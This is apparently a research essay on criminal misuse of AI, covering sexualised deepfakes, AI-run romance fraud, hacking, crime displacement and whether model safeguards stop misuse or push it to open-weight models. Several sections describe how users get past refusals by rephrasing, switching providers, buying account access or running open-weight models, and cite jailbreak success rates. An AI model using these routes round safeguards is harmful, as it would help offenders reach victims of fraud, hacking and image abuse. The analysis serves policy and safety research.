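Counts of images don't show how many people asked for them. The 1.8 million could have come from 900,000 users who made two each or from 18,000 who made a hundred each. The evidence about whom they target is better. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 16,876 requests for AI-made nude images on the anonymous message board 4chan, and about three-quarters were for images of people who weren't celebrities. The paper concludes that users mostly target people in their own social circles. That seems likely, though some targets may have been strangers whose pictures users found online.

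Most of these users couldn't get what they wanted by asking. Only about 23 per cent of the requests on 4chan received a matching response. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found responses to only 62 of 17,702 requests to generate an image, or about 0.35 per cent. The rates are so far apart that the two studies were probably counting different things, but in both, many more people wanted images than received them.

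Some users learned to make the images themselves. Of 172 named users in *It Takes a Forum* who posted such content, 71 had previously held other roles on the forums, and some changed roles after contact with members who taught the methods. Grok's users didn't need to learn anything, because Grok made the images on request.

A tool that anyone can use also attracts people who wouldn't join a forum, pay a stranger or spend an evening learning software. They might still type one sentence on a social network where thousands of others are doing the same. These people are probably what Cornish and Clarke called mundane offenders. If so, AI created many new offenders here as well as helping existing ones.

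### Fraud

Fraudsters need time more than technical skill, because winning someone's trust may take hundreds of messages. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting once they had used up their message allowance.

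The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person who wrote one message every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960, so the studio would have needed about 175 people writing every day to match them. The studio still mixed in real workers, about one for every three personas, because suspicious users might ask for a video call, which the personas couldn't make.

The studio's operators ran a business, recruited staff and hid their payment system from the app stores' reviewers, so they weren't beginners. They used AI as cheap labour for the part of the fraud that used to take the most time. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the users lost.

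Sending more messages doesn't bring in proportionally more money. Romance scammers on the forums said that people were becoming warier of automated conversations, and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to AI companions. But higher volume can make up for much of the lower success rate. A gang that holds ten times as many conversations, each a fifth as likely to lead to a payment, still doubles its income.

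Beginners may not find it so easy. When forum members discussed copying an AI-generated "influencer" who made money online, one predicted that 4,995 of every 5,000 people who tried would fail. This member argued that the successful ones had money for advertising and many fake followers. The figure is a guess, but Hughes and colleagues similarly found that only a small part of the community earned a steady income from other schemes.

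Political propagandists face a similar bottleneck, because they still have to find readers even when AI makes the writing almost free. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic found that most of those it identified drew little visible response.

### Who gets noticed

An AI company can see only what its own users do, so it can't observe someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and it may see only part of an operation that uses several companies' models. It also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

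These choices can greatly distort who appears to be misusing AI. Suppose 1,000 novices and 50 experts misuse a model. The company catches 60 per cent of the novices but only 20 per cent of the experts, because they hide better. It then writes about half of the experts it caught but only one in every hundred of the novices, because most of the novices' attempts are dull. Readers would learn of six novices and five experts, and might think the two groups were about equally common, when 95 per cent of the people misusing the model were novices.

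The bias can also run the other way, since successful experts are probably the people about whom the least is known. AWS learned so much about the FortiGate attacker because that person had left attack plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker might have carried out the same attack unnoticed. In biology, Anthropic regards openly harmful requests as a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated, since a skilled person can make the same work look like ordinary science.

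Forums have different biases because members boast, speculate and repeat the news. A long discussion of AI hacking may therefore not involve any actual attacks. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have a commercial reason to present a criminal's small experiment as a major new threat.

No source compares these attackers with similar people who lacked AI, so any estimate of how much AI helped them is a judgement. The evidence also lags behind the technology. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, which involved copying a model's abilities, used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

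The table shows what the cases suggest so far. Skill means what the attackers could probably do before they had AI.

| Domain | Attackers' skill | Main effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked espionage | Expert | More targets for the same staff, and faster recovery from detection |
| Data theft and extortion | Experienced criminals, with uneven technical skill | Faster thefts from unfamiliar systems |
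| Break-ins at poorly protected organisations | Low to medium | Many more victims, but little success against good defences |
| Small-time cybercrime on open forums, to the end of 2025 | Mostly low | Time saved for people who could already code, and little change for beginners |
| Missile development in Yemen | Skilled with hardware, short of software engineers | A missing skill filled, with no known working weapon |
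| Biological research open to misuse | Trained scientists | Faster planning, analysis and writing, with no known attack |
| Sexualised images of real people | None needed | Many more people able to offend, and millions of images |
| Romance fraud and spam | Organised, with little need for technical skill | Far more conversations and content for the same labour |

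## When one route to crime is closed, how much crime moves elsewhere?

When an AI company bans a fraud gang, or a hospital fixes the flaw that let intruders in, the offenders may give up or switch to another tool or victim. Early critics of situational prevention expected such shifts, and researchers have since looked for them in more than a hundred evaluations. The researchers usually found that prevention stopped more crime than it moved, but they mostly studied burglary, car theft and street crime.

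### Six kinds of displacement

Displacement is a shift of crime to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender after a preventive measure. The examples in the table come from a review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The review covers studies published up to March 2021.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Offenders move to streets near an area that police have started to patrol |
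| Time | Offenders wait out a patrol that they think is temporary |
| Target | Burglars turn to businesses after householders mark their property |
| Method | Pirates change tactics after authorities guard shipping more closely |
| Offence | Robbery and vehicle theft rise after householders fit devices against burglary |
| Offender | Port employees start helping cocaine smugglers after a port tightens its security |

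Crime can continue without any offender adapting if a new offender replaces the old one. For example, when police arrest a drug dealer, someone else may take over the corner and keep selling.

A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places, targets or methods it covers, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders rarely know exactly where a police operation ends, so they may avoid the neighbouring streets too. Some may decide the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort.

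A measure can succeed even if it displaces crime. If robbers take up shoplifting instead, the number of crimes may stay the same while the harm falls. But the harm can also grow, for instance if car thieves start breaking into houses to get the keys.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) provides the best-known figures, from a review of 102 evaluations of situational prevention. The evaluations contained 574 observations, each a check for one kind of displacement or diffusion. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was smaller on average than the reduction from prevention, although only 13 of the studies had the data to compare the two.

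The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, an American guide for police, breaks down nearly all these observations by kind.

| What might have changed | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion are almost equally common overall, but only because researchers checked for changes of place so often. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28 per cent) and diffusion in 52 (17 per cent). Online offenders have little reason to move to the next street and can easily change their methods or targets, so these rows are a better guide to AI misuse. They are less reassuring than the total, though displacement still appeared in a minority of observations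 in every row. None of the observations concerned a change of offender.

These percentages are rough, according to the guide's own *Appendix A*. Two reviewers judged whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A rise in burglary near a protected estate is consistent with displacement but could have another cause.

CREST's newer review reports that 38 of the 69 studies that looked for displacement found some (55 per cent). That figure can be higher than Guerette and Bowers's 26 per cent without contradicting it, because CREST counted studies and they counted individual checks. If a study includes three independent checks, each with a 26 per cent chance of finding displacement, its chance of finding some is $1 - 0.74^3$, or about 60 per cent. CREST also reports that 30 of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion found it. The two sets of studies were different,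 however, and CREST warns that many had designs too weak to show what had caused the changes.

Reviews of policing are more consistent, at least on whether crime moves to other places. In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues found 44 suitable studies, 16 of which had enough data to combine in a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the areas that police targeted. It didn't change significantly in the surrounding areas, though it tended to fall. A later review of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), found no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

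### The Jersey City experiment

Most of these evaluations set out to measure whether crime fell and checked for displacement only afterwards. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment designed to find displacement. The researchers chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one known for street prostitution and the other for drug dealing and violence. Police concentrated on these areas and gave the surrounding blocks no extra attention. Trained observers then recorded what they saw on the streets during more than 6,000 periods of 20 minutes each.

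In the first month, visible prostitution fell by almost 70 per cent in the area targeted for it. After an adjustment for citywide trends, it also fell by 63 per cent in the adjacent blocks and by 55 per cent in those slightly further away. Visible drug activity fell by 55 per cent in the other target area. It seemed to fall nearby too, but there was too little of it there to be confident. The experiment had no comparison areas, so the evidence that policing caused the falls depends on how well the citywide adjustment worked.

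Interviews with 98 people arrested in the two areas helped explain why so few moved. Only three of those involved in prostitution and six of those arrested in the drug area said they had moved their business to another area. Most offenders lived close to where they worked and felt safer among people they knew. Dealers also feared rivals in other areas. "It ain't your turf," one said. These interviews probably understate movement, because someone who had left for good was unlikely to be arrested in the old area.

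Changes of method were more common. Some of the women began arranging to meet clients in advance so that they didn't have to wait on the street. The observers counted only what they could see, so they would have recorded this as a fall in prostitution. The researchers learned only from the interviews that some of the apparent success was adaptation. Weisburd and colleagues argue that the change may still have been an improvement, since there was less disorder on the street and probably less prostitution overall.

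### Why some displacement goes unnoticed

Police records normally show where a crime happened, so movement between places is fairly easy to measure. Suppose thefts in a protected area fall from 100 to 60 and thefts next door rise from 50 to 58, while a similar area elsewhere sees no change. The protection appears to have cut thefts in the first area by 40 but moved 8 of them next door, for a net reduction of 32.

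To do the same for methods, a researcher needs to know how offenders committed each crime, which police may not have recorded. The researcher also has to guess which new methods to look for, and the most successful may be those that victims don't notice. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, or seldom reported. Official figures would then show a fall in crime even if offenders committed as many crimes as before.

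When new offenders replace old ones, the change is even harder to detect, because police never solve most crimes and researchers don't know who committed them before or after the measure. If ten burglars give up and ten others replace them, the number of burglaries stays the same. Researchers would probably conclude that the measure had no effect, even though it stopped all ten original burglars.

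Offenders can also take longer to adapt than a study lasts. A one-year evaluation will miss a method that takes them several years to work out, as happened with car theft.

### Joyriders and professional car thieves

An electronic immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting without the right key. It ended hot-wiring, once a popular way to steal cars. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing theft rates in the Netherlands for 24 car models before and after each model had the device as standard.

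Cars with an engine immobiliser were 72 per cent less likely to be stolen. The risk to older cars without one rose by about 26 per cent, although that estimate was imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46 per cent. The published version of their paper, *The engine immobiliser*, gives a net reduction of 40 per cent.

The effect on total thefts in a given year also depends on how many cars have immobilisers. Suppose thieves would otherwise take 100 cars a year at random, and half of all cars have immobilisers. The devices prevent 72 per cent of the 50 thefts that would have involved protected cars, or 36 thefts. If thieves replace a third of these by stealing 12 more unprotected cars, total thefts fall from 100 to 76, and the risk to each unprotected car rises by 24 per cent. If only a tenth of cars have immobilisers, the total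 falls by about 5.

Something similar may have happened in Australia, where car theft kept rising until 2001 even though immobilisers had appeared around 1990. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a report for Britain's Home Office, that other upward pressures on crime outweighed the effect of immobilisers while thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars. In all seven countries they studied, thefts fell by 34 to 46 per cent in the five years after half of all vehicles had immobilisers. The share of thefts that police solved in England and Wales barely changed, so immobilisers seem to have worked by making theft harder rather than riskier.

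Morgan and colleagues conclude that better security put off all but the most committed car thieves. Thefts fell a great deal, but some of the remaining thieves turned to more harmful methods, such as robbing drivers or burgling houses for car keys.

Farrell and Brown (2016) report that better vehicle security reduced joyriding and other temporary thefts sooner, and by more, than it reduced permanent thefts. This was not obvious in advance. Van Ours and Vollaard reasoned that thieves who sold cars wanted new ones, which would all have immobilisers within a few years, while joyriders could keep taking old cars for much longer. Joyriders apparently gave up despite this easy alternative, while some professionals found ways around a much bigger obstacle. The comparison is indirect because Farrell and Brown considered several kinds of security, not just immobilisers.

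About ten years after immobilisers appeared, thieves learned to start cars without the original key by reprogramming the electronics. The method required equipment, preparation and technical knowledge, so it suited professionals better than opportunists. In 2016, Morgan and colleagues noted that few thieves seemed to be using such technology. The explanation that worried them most was that experienced thieves had not yet taught casual ones how to use it. AI could spread this kind of knowledge more quickly, although a casual thief would still need the equipment.

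### Drug producers, hijackers and smugglers

Controls on methamphetamine ingredients also affected small and large producers differently. In the mid-2000s the United States restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which small illegal laboratories relied on. Police then found far fewer of these laboratories, at least for some years, but Mexican criminal organisations kept the market supplied. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine as well, these organisations switched to other ingredients. They had chemists and wholesale suppliers, whereas many small producers had been buying from a local pharmacy. Some small producers adapted too.

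Terrorists can change their methods too. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied attacks before and after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which metal detectors could not prevent, became more common. Enders and Sandler thought that groups seeking hostages and publicity had switched to methods that didn't require a plane. A hijacker who only wanted to fly to Cuba had no such alternative. The evidence is less clear than in the immobiliser study because every airport introduced detectors at about the same time, and the United States and Cuba made an agreement against hijacking that year.

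In Rotterdam, criminals seem to have responded to tighter port security by recruiting employees of port companies and government agencies, who helped cocaine smugglers bypass security checks or supplied them with information and access cards. This was the only case that CREST found, in the studies it reviewed, of a change in who committed the crime. CREST gives no figures for it, so it is unclear whether total smuggling fell.

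The Rotterdam case does show that an organisation with money can buy a resource it can't develop itself. A smuggler who can't get past a gate may be able to pay someone who can. This is costly and risky, so tighter security may still reduce smuggling. But the added security is much less of a deterrent to an established gang than to people who lack money and contacts.

### Takedowns of attack services

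The best evidence on online crime concerns booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters can cost a few dollars a month and require almost no skill to use. Most customers are novices who rely on the operators' technical ability, so closing a service could affect customers and operators differently.

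In December 2018 the FBI seized the websites of 15 booters. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, looked for the effects in data from three large internet networks. Booters often magnify an attack by sending requests to other people's computers without the owners' knowledge. Traffic to these computers fell at once, but Kopp and colleagues found no significant change in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks. Other researchers, using different data, found that attacks fell for a few weeks.

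Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They had unusually good data, partly because they hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
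| Attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for at most about six weeks | No clear change |

The fall in attacks after the first operation may be partly seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the police operation's effect.

The booters that came back received 80 to 90 per cent less traffic on their new websites than on their old ones, even though most of the new addresses were nearly identical. Attacks still returned to their previous level, so other suppliers must have replaced the lost services or customers must have found other ways to attack.

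Nobody could track individual customers, so the evidence about where they went is indirect. About a quarter of the internet addresses that connected to the seized sites connected to more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The two largest booters survived both operations and already accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported. After the December operation they grew no faster than before, and the recovery came from small new services. In 2018, by contrast, a large surviving booter had taken over much of the market. British police had also set up fake booters to attract and warn customers, and these received about 7,000 visits over two months.

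The operators' responses suggest why the second operation achieved so little. Almost half of the booters seized in December never returned. One operator wrote that the income was too risky and unsustainable, and another was soon looking for work as a programmer. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already come back once, so the police were now dealing mostly with people who didn't give up easily. Vu and colleagues think takedowns may drive out only the less committed. If so, each round of takedowns leaves a more committed group, and the same measure will seem to work less well each time.

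Customers seem easier to discourage. Very few took basic steps to hide their identity, which fits the view that they had little technical skill. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who searched for attack services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

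Vu and colleagues argue that it would be a success if only skilled individuals could carry out these attacks, instead of anyone being able to buy them. Success depends on customers being unable to do the work themselves after losing their supplier. That is less certain with AI agents that can carry out attacks for unskilled users.

### What predicts displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three things that determine whether offenders move: how motivated they are, how familiar they are with other targets and methods, and whether other opportunities are close at hand. A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Suppose an offender loses one method and considers another. Learning the new method and getting the equipment has a one-off cost $S$. Each crime committed with it brings a net gain $g$, after allowing for effort, risk and failed attempts. An offender who expects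 to commit $k$ more crimes will switch if

$$k\,g > S.$$

Suppose two car thieves are equally skilled and differ only in commitment. A new way to steal cars takes 100 hours to master, and each theft is then worth 10 hours of work. The joyrider would take only five more cars, worth 50 hours in total, and so gives up. The professional expects to steal 200 cars, worth 2,000 hours, and learns the new method.

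Skilled offenders are more likely to switch because they learn faster (a lower $S$) and fail less often (a higher $g$). A close substitute also makes switching more likely, since the offender can reuse old habits and contacts. Without a close substitute, even people who want money may stop. When banks improved security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no sign that the offenders had turned to robbing banks. After police closed off a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade altogether. They had seen it as an easy way to make money and were not committed to it.

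The calculation suits people who commit the same crime repeatedly. It is of little use for someone planning a single mass killing, whom extra effort is unlikely to deter. In that case, the benefit of closing one route depends on whether the attacker can carry out any alternative and how much harm it would do. If blocking a biological attack leads to a bombing instead, far fewer people may die.

AI can reduce $S$ by teaching the new method. If it cut the 100 hours to 30, switching would be worthwhile for the joyrider, who expects to gain 50 hours. The professional would have switched anyway, and would now do so sooner. The additional displacement would come mainly from less committed people, who in the past have usually given up. Nearly all the evidence on displacement predates this kind of help, so it may understate how readily amateurs will adapt when they lack only knowledge. It should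 be a better guide where switching also takes equipment, money or the trust of other criminals.

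## Do safeguards on AI models prevent misuse or move it to other tools?

If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can open another in seconds. The alternative is close, familiar and often free, and these traits predict that misuse will move to it. But the second chatbot may refuse too, and the remaining options are usually slower, riskier or worse.

### Six responses to a refusal

The table gives rough judgements of how much time, effort or money each response takes. They fit hacking and fraud better than biology, where the older methods can take years to learn.

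| Response | Money | Skill and delay for a novice | Skill and delay for an expert | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | None | Loses the whole attack if AI was supplying a missing skill | Loses some speed | Only the request the provider has already seen |
| Rephrase the request | None | Minutes to hours, often without success | Minutes, since the expert needs less help | Grows with each attempt, and may lead to a ban |
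| Switch provider | None, or a subscription | Minutes | Minutes | A second company sees the requests |
| Use an open-weight model | Powerful hardware or rented computing | Perhaps days of setting up, for a weaker model | Perhaps hours, for a weaker model | None on the user's own computer |
| Buy a criminal service | A fee | Little skill, but time to find an honest seller | Little, and the expert can judge quality | Sellers, payment records and undercover police |
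| Return to older methods | Little | Weeks or months of learning | None | The same as before AI |

A refusal mostly slows experts down, because they can set up an open-weight model themselves and still know how to work without AI. Most ways around a refusal are harder for a novice who was relying on AI for a skill they lack. Participants in RAND's hacking trial found that even rephrasing a request took effort.

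Users can easily switch providers, so one permissive company can undo much of the protection the others provide. Suppose four companies' models each refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests, and a user tries all four. If the refusals are independent, all four models refuse the same request 66 per cent of the time ($0.9^4$), so about a third of requests get an answer from at least one model. If three companies improve to 99 per cent while the fourth falls to 50, all four refuse only 49 per cent of the time ($0.99^3 \times 0.5$), so more than half of requests get an answer.

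In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the paper.

### What forum users did

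The forum study by Hughes and colleagues contains some of the most direct evidence of how people respond to safeguards. Early on, forum members often bypassed the safeguards on mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they became frustrated because bypass methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models that they could run offline, where a method that works keeps working. But they found these models much less useful, slow and demanding to run.

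Hughes and colleagues, who were generally sceptical of claims about AI and crime, concluded, somewhat to their surprise, that safeguards had made large-scale misuse harder for beginners. Their evidence fits partial displacement, in which some people moved to a worse tool. They didn't count how many moved, gave up or eventually got what they wanted. Open-weight models have improved greatly since the researchers collected their data.

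Forum members clearly preferred mainstream products, even over chatbots advertised for crime. They actively traded accounts on the main chatbots and asked for help getting around bans. But this trade is a poor measure of how many banned users return, because many buyers had only reached their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account.

The preference seems to have lasted into 2026. Sophos found sellers offering shared or brokered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and their posts quickly attracted interest. People wouldn't pay for such access if free open-weight models served them as well. But Sophos also saw a forum member promoting a free hacking assistant that runs on the user's own computer, so some people are at least considering local tools.

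Some attackers use several companies' models. A forum post examined by Sophos described an attacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks and tried ChatGPT for additional information. The FortiGate attacker also used more than one commercial AI service. Neither case shows that a refusal led the attacker to another model, because people also use several models for their different strengths.

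### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the most important substitute because nobody can withdraw them or improve the safeguards on downloaded copies, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. People usually describe how good a substitute they are by their lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open one matching it.

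AISI measured the lag on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the models' general ability using their scores on a common index.

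| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder | Hacking tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

The lag in hacking seems to have shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, so public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

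Raschka also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since its release. The 64-day gap at release is the better guide to how long safeguards delayed access to that level of ability, while the 93-day gap is the age of the best freely available ability now.

Money is not much of an obstacle. At advertised prices, a long attack attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

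Those prices are for models that run on a company's computers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a typical home computer. Most people who want a model this large would have to rent computing power, and a company that hosts the model for them could monitor their use. A well-funded group can avoid such monitoring by buying its own machines, while a novice may have to settle for a smaller, weaker model.

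### What the lag buys

During the lag, attackers can't get equal help from an open-weight model, so a good safeguard on the closed model keeps that help from most of them. Once an open-weight model catches up, the safeguard is still an inconvenience, but anyone who can run the open-weight model can avoid it. Based on the hacking estimates above, a safeguard therefore delays most attackers' access to each new level of ability by roughly four to seven months.

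Since closed models keep improving, safeguards can also keep people who rely on open-weight models continually behind. Let $L$ be the lag and $D$ the time it takes for the length of hacking task that AI can complete to double. The best closed models can then complete tasks

$$2^{L/D}$$

times as long as the best open ones. Lyptus estimated that $D$ had been 5.7 months since 2024, the same as its estimate of the lag, so closed models could complete tasks about twice as long. If the lag fell to three months, they could complete tasks only 1.4 times as long.

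The extra months help only if defenders use them. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also good at autonomously building complete attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and had given some security companies early access.

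Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install a fix. If a closed model finds a flaw and a hospital takes nine months to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for two months if open-weight models lag closed ones by seven months, and for five months if they lag by four. Open-weight models can help defenders too. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that works against one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, calls that argument overstated and says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

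Open-weight models are already capable enough for some attacks. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, better safeguards on closed models wouldn't have prevented this.

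These estimates cover hacking and general ability, and AISI warns against applying its results to anything else. In biology, a delay of a few months may matter less to a determined attacker, whose project could take a year anyway. The delay is more effective against people who lose interest, but it can't stop those who first think of an attack after the open-weight model is released.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

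A company that releases open weights can still limit what the model knows. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

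| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. K3 was already a capable model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found it better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June.

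How much the cuts matter depends on the attack. If an attacker needs to exploit three flaws in a row and has one try at each, the chance of success falls from $0.905^3$, or 74 per cent, to $0.81^3$, or 53 per cent. If exploiting any one of three flaws is enough, the chance falls only from 99.9 to 99.3 per cent. This assumes the flaws are as hard as those in Moonshot's test and the attempts are independent. An expert could finish some of the exploits the model fails to complete, so the cuts probably hinder novices more.

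The released model still scored 65.7 per cent on one test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 per cent. Moonshot was therefore able to remove some hacking ability without an obvious loss elsewhere. But exploiting software flaws relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which is probably why so much of the hacking ability remained. Removing the rest might make the model worse at the work its customers want.

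This limit stays with every copy that people download, unlike a filter on a company's website. Someone with enough expertise, data and computing power might train the missing skill back in, but a beginner probably couldn't. As with refusals, though, the protection depends on the least careful developer, because downloading DeepSeek's higher-scoring model is easier than retraining Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the cuts, Kimi would have scored 9.5 points higher and beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8. Moonshot's cuts therefore lowered the best score available from the two models by only 4.8 points.

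### Are safeguards pointless once open-weight models exist?

Some people think governments and companies worry too much about closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run agents could transform criminal hacking because they help with many different tasks and no provider monitors them. This is a serious argument about professional criminals, who can afford the hardware. A gang that extorts money from companies can also easily pay $1,000 for a working browser exploit.

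The argument that substitutes make safeguards pointless is much less convincing for casual offenders. People could already buy fake sexual images or learn to make them, yet Grok's willingness to produce them on request led to millions of images within days. It should have made little difference if substitutes were enough. Hughes and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that takes real effort to misuse from one that any untrained person can misuse at once. Some of Grok's users would surely have made images another way, but it is hard to believe that most would have.

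The claim that safeguards are pointless also depends on every substitute being as useful as the original. If a refusal moves someone from a model that would give them a 60 per cent chance of success to one that would give them a 30 per cent chance, they still attack, but the expected number of successes halves.

### Does the evidence on displacement transfer?

Others point to criminology, where researchers who checked for displacement found it only about a quarter of the time. That finding is encouraging, but there are two good reasons to doubt that it applies to AI.

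Chatbots are unusually close substitutes for one another. Someone who switches only has to type the same request into another chatbot, while a drug dealer who moves a few streets away may lose customers and meet violent rivals.

Copying is also free. In the calculation for car thieves, an offender switches methods if the expected gain, $kg$, exceeds the one-off cost of learning the new method, $S$. Each thief has to pay that cost separately. When the new method is a piece of software, one skilled person can do the work and $m$ people can share it, so each of them will switch if

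$$k\,g > \frac{S}{m} + u ,$$

where $u$ is the cost of getting and using a copy. Suppose a tool takes 100 hours to build and 200 people share the cost. Each pays the equivalent of half an hour. If using the tool takes another two hours, even someone who expects to gain only the equivalent of three hours' work will switch. One expert's adaptation can therefore displace hundreds of novices who would never have adapted by themselves.

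Sharing is also difficult because beginners on the forums had trouble telling useful products from worthless ones, and a seller needs customers' trust as well as working software. The nearest precedent is probably the closure of booters. Attacks soon recovered, although some operators and customers seem to have given up.

A randomised trial could measure how much of AI's help survives a refusal. Everyone would attempt the same harmless task, such as breaking into a practice network, with the ordinary internet. One group would have no AI, another would have a leading model without safeguards, and a third would have the same model with safeguards and permission to use any other AI tool. If their success rates are $c$, $a$ and $b$, the share of AI's help that people recover by rephrasing or switching is

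$$\frac{b-c}{a-c}.$$

Suppose novices succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI, 40 per cent with the unrestricted model, and 16 per cent with the restricted model and substitute tools. They recover 6 of the 30 percentage points that the unrestricted model added, or a fifth of its help. If the figures for experts are 70, 90 and 88 per cent, they recover nine-tenths. The safeguard would then be very effective against novices and nearly useless against experts. Researchers would have to give participants enough time to set up alternatives, and repeat the trial as open-weight models improve.

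Volunteers don't fear arrest and may be more or less persistent than criminals, so records of real behaviour would matter too. AI companies could check whether people they ban reappear on one another's services, and whether frauds or break-ins fall after a company tightens its safeguards. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of services that make abusive images. If safeguards make the images harder to produce, sellers should be able to charge more. But prices also depend on demand and competition, so a fall wouldn't prove the safeguards had failed.

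## Which measures suit novices, which suit experts, and which come first?

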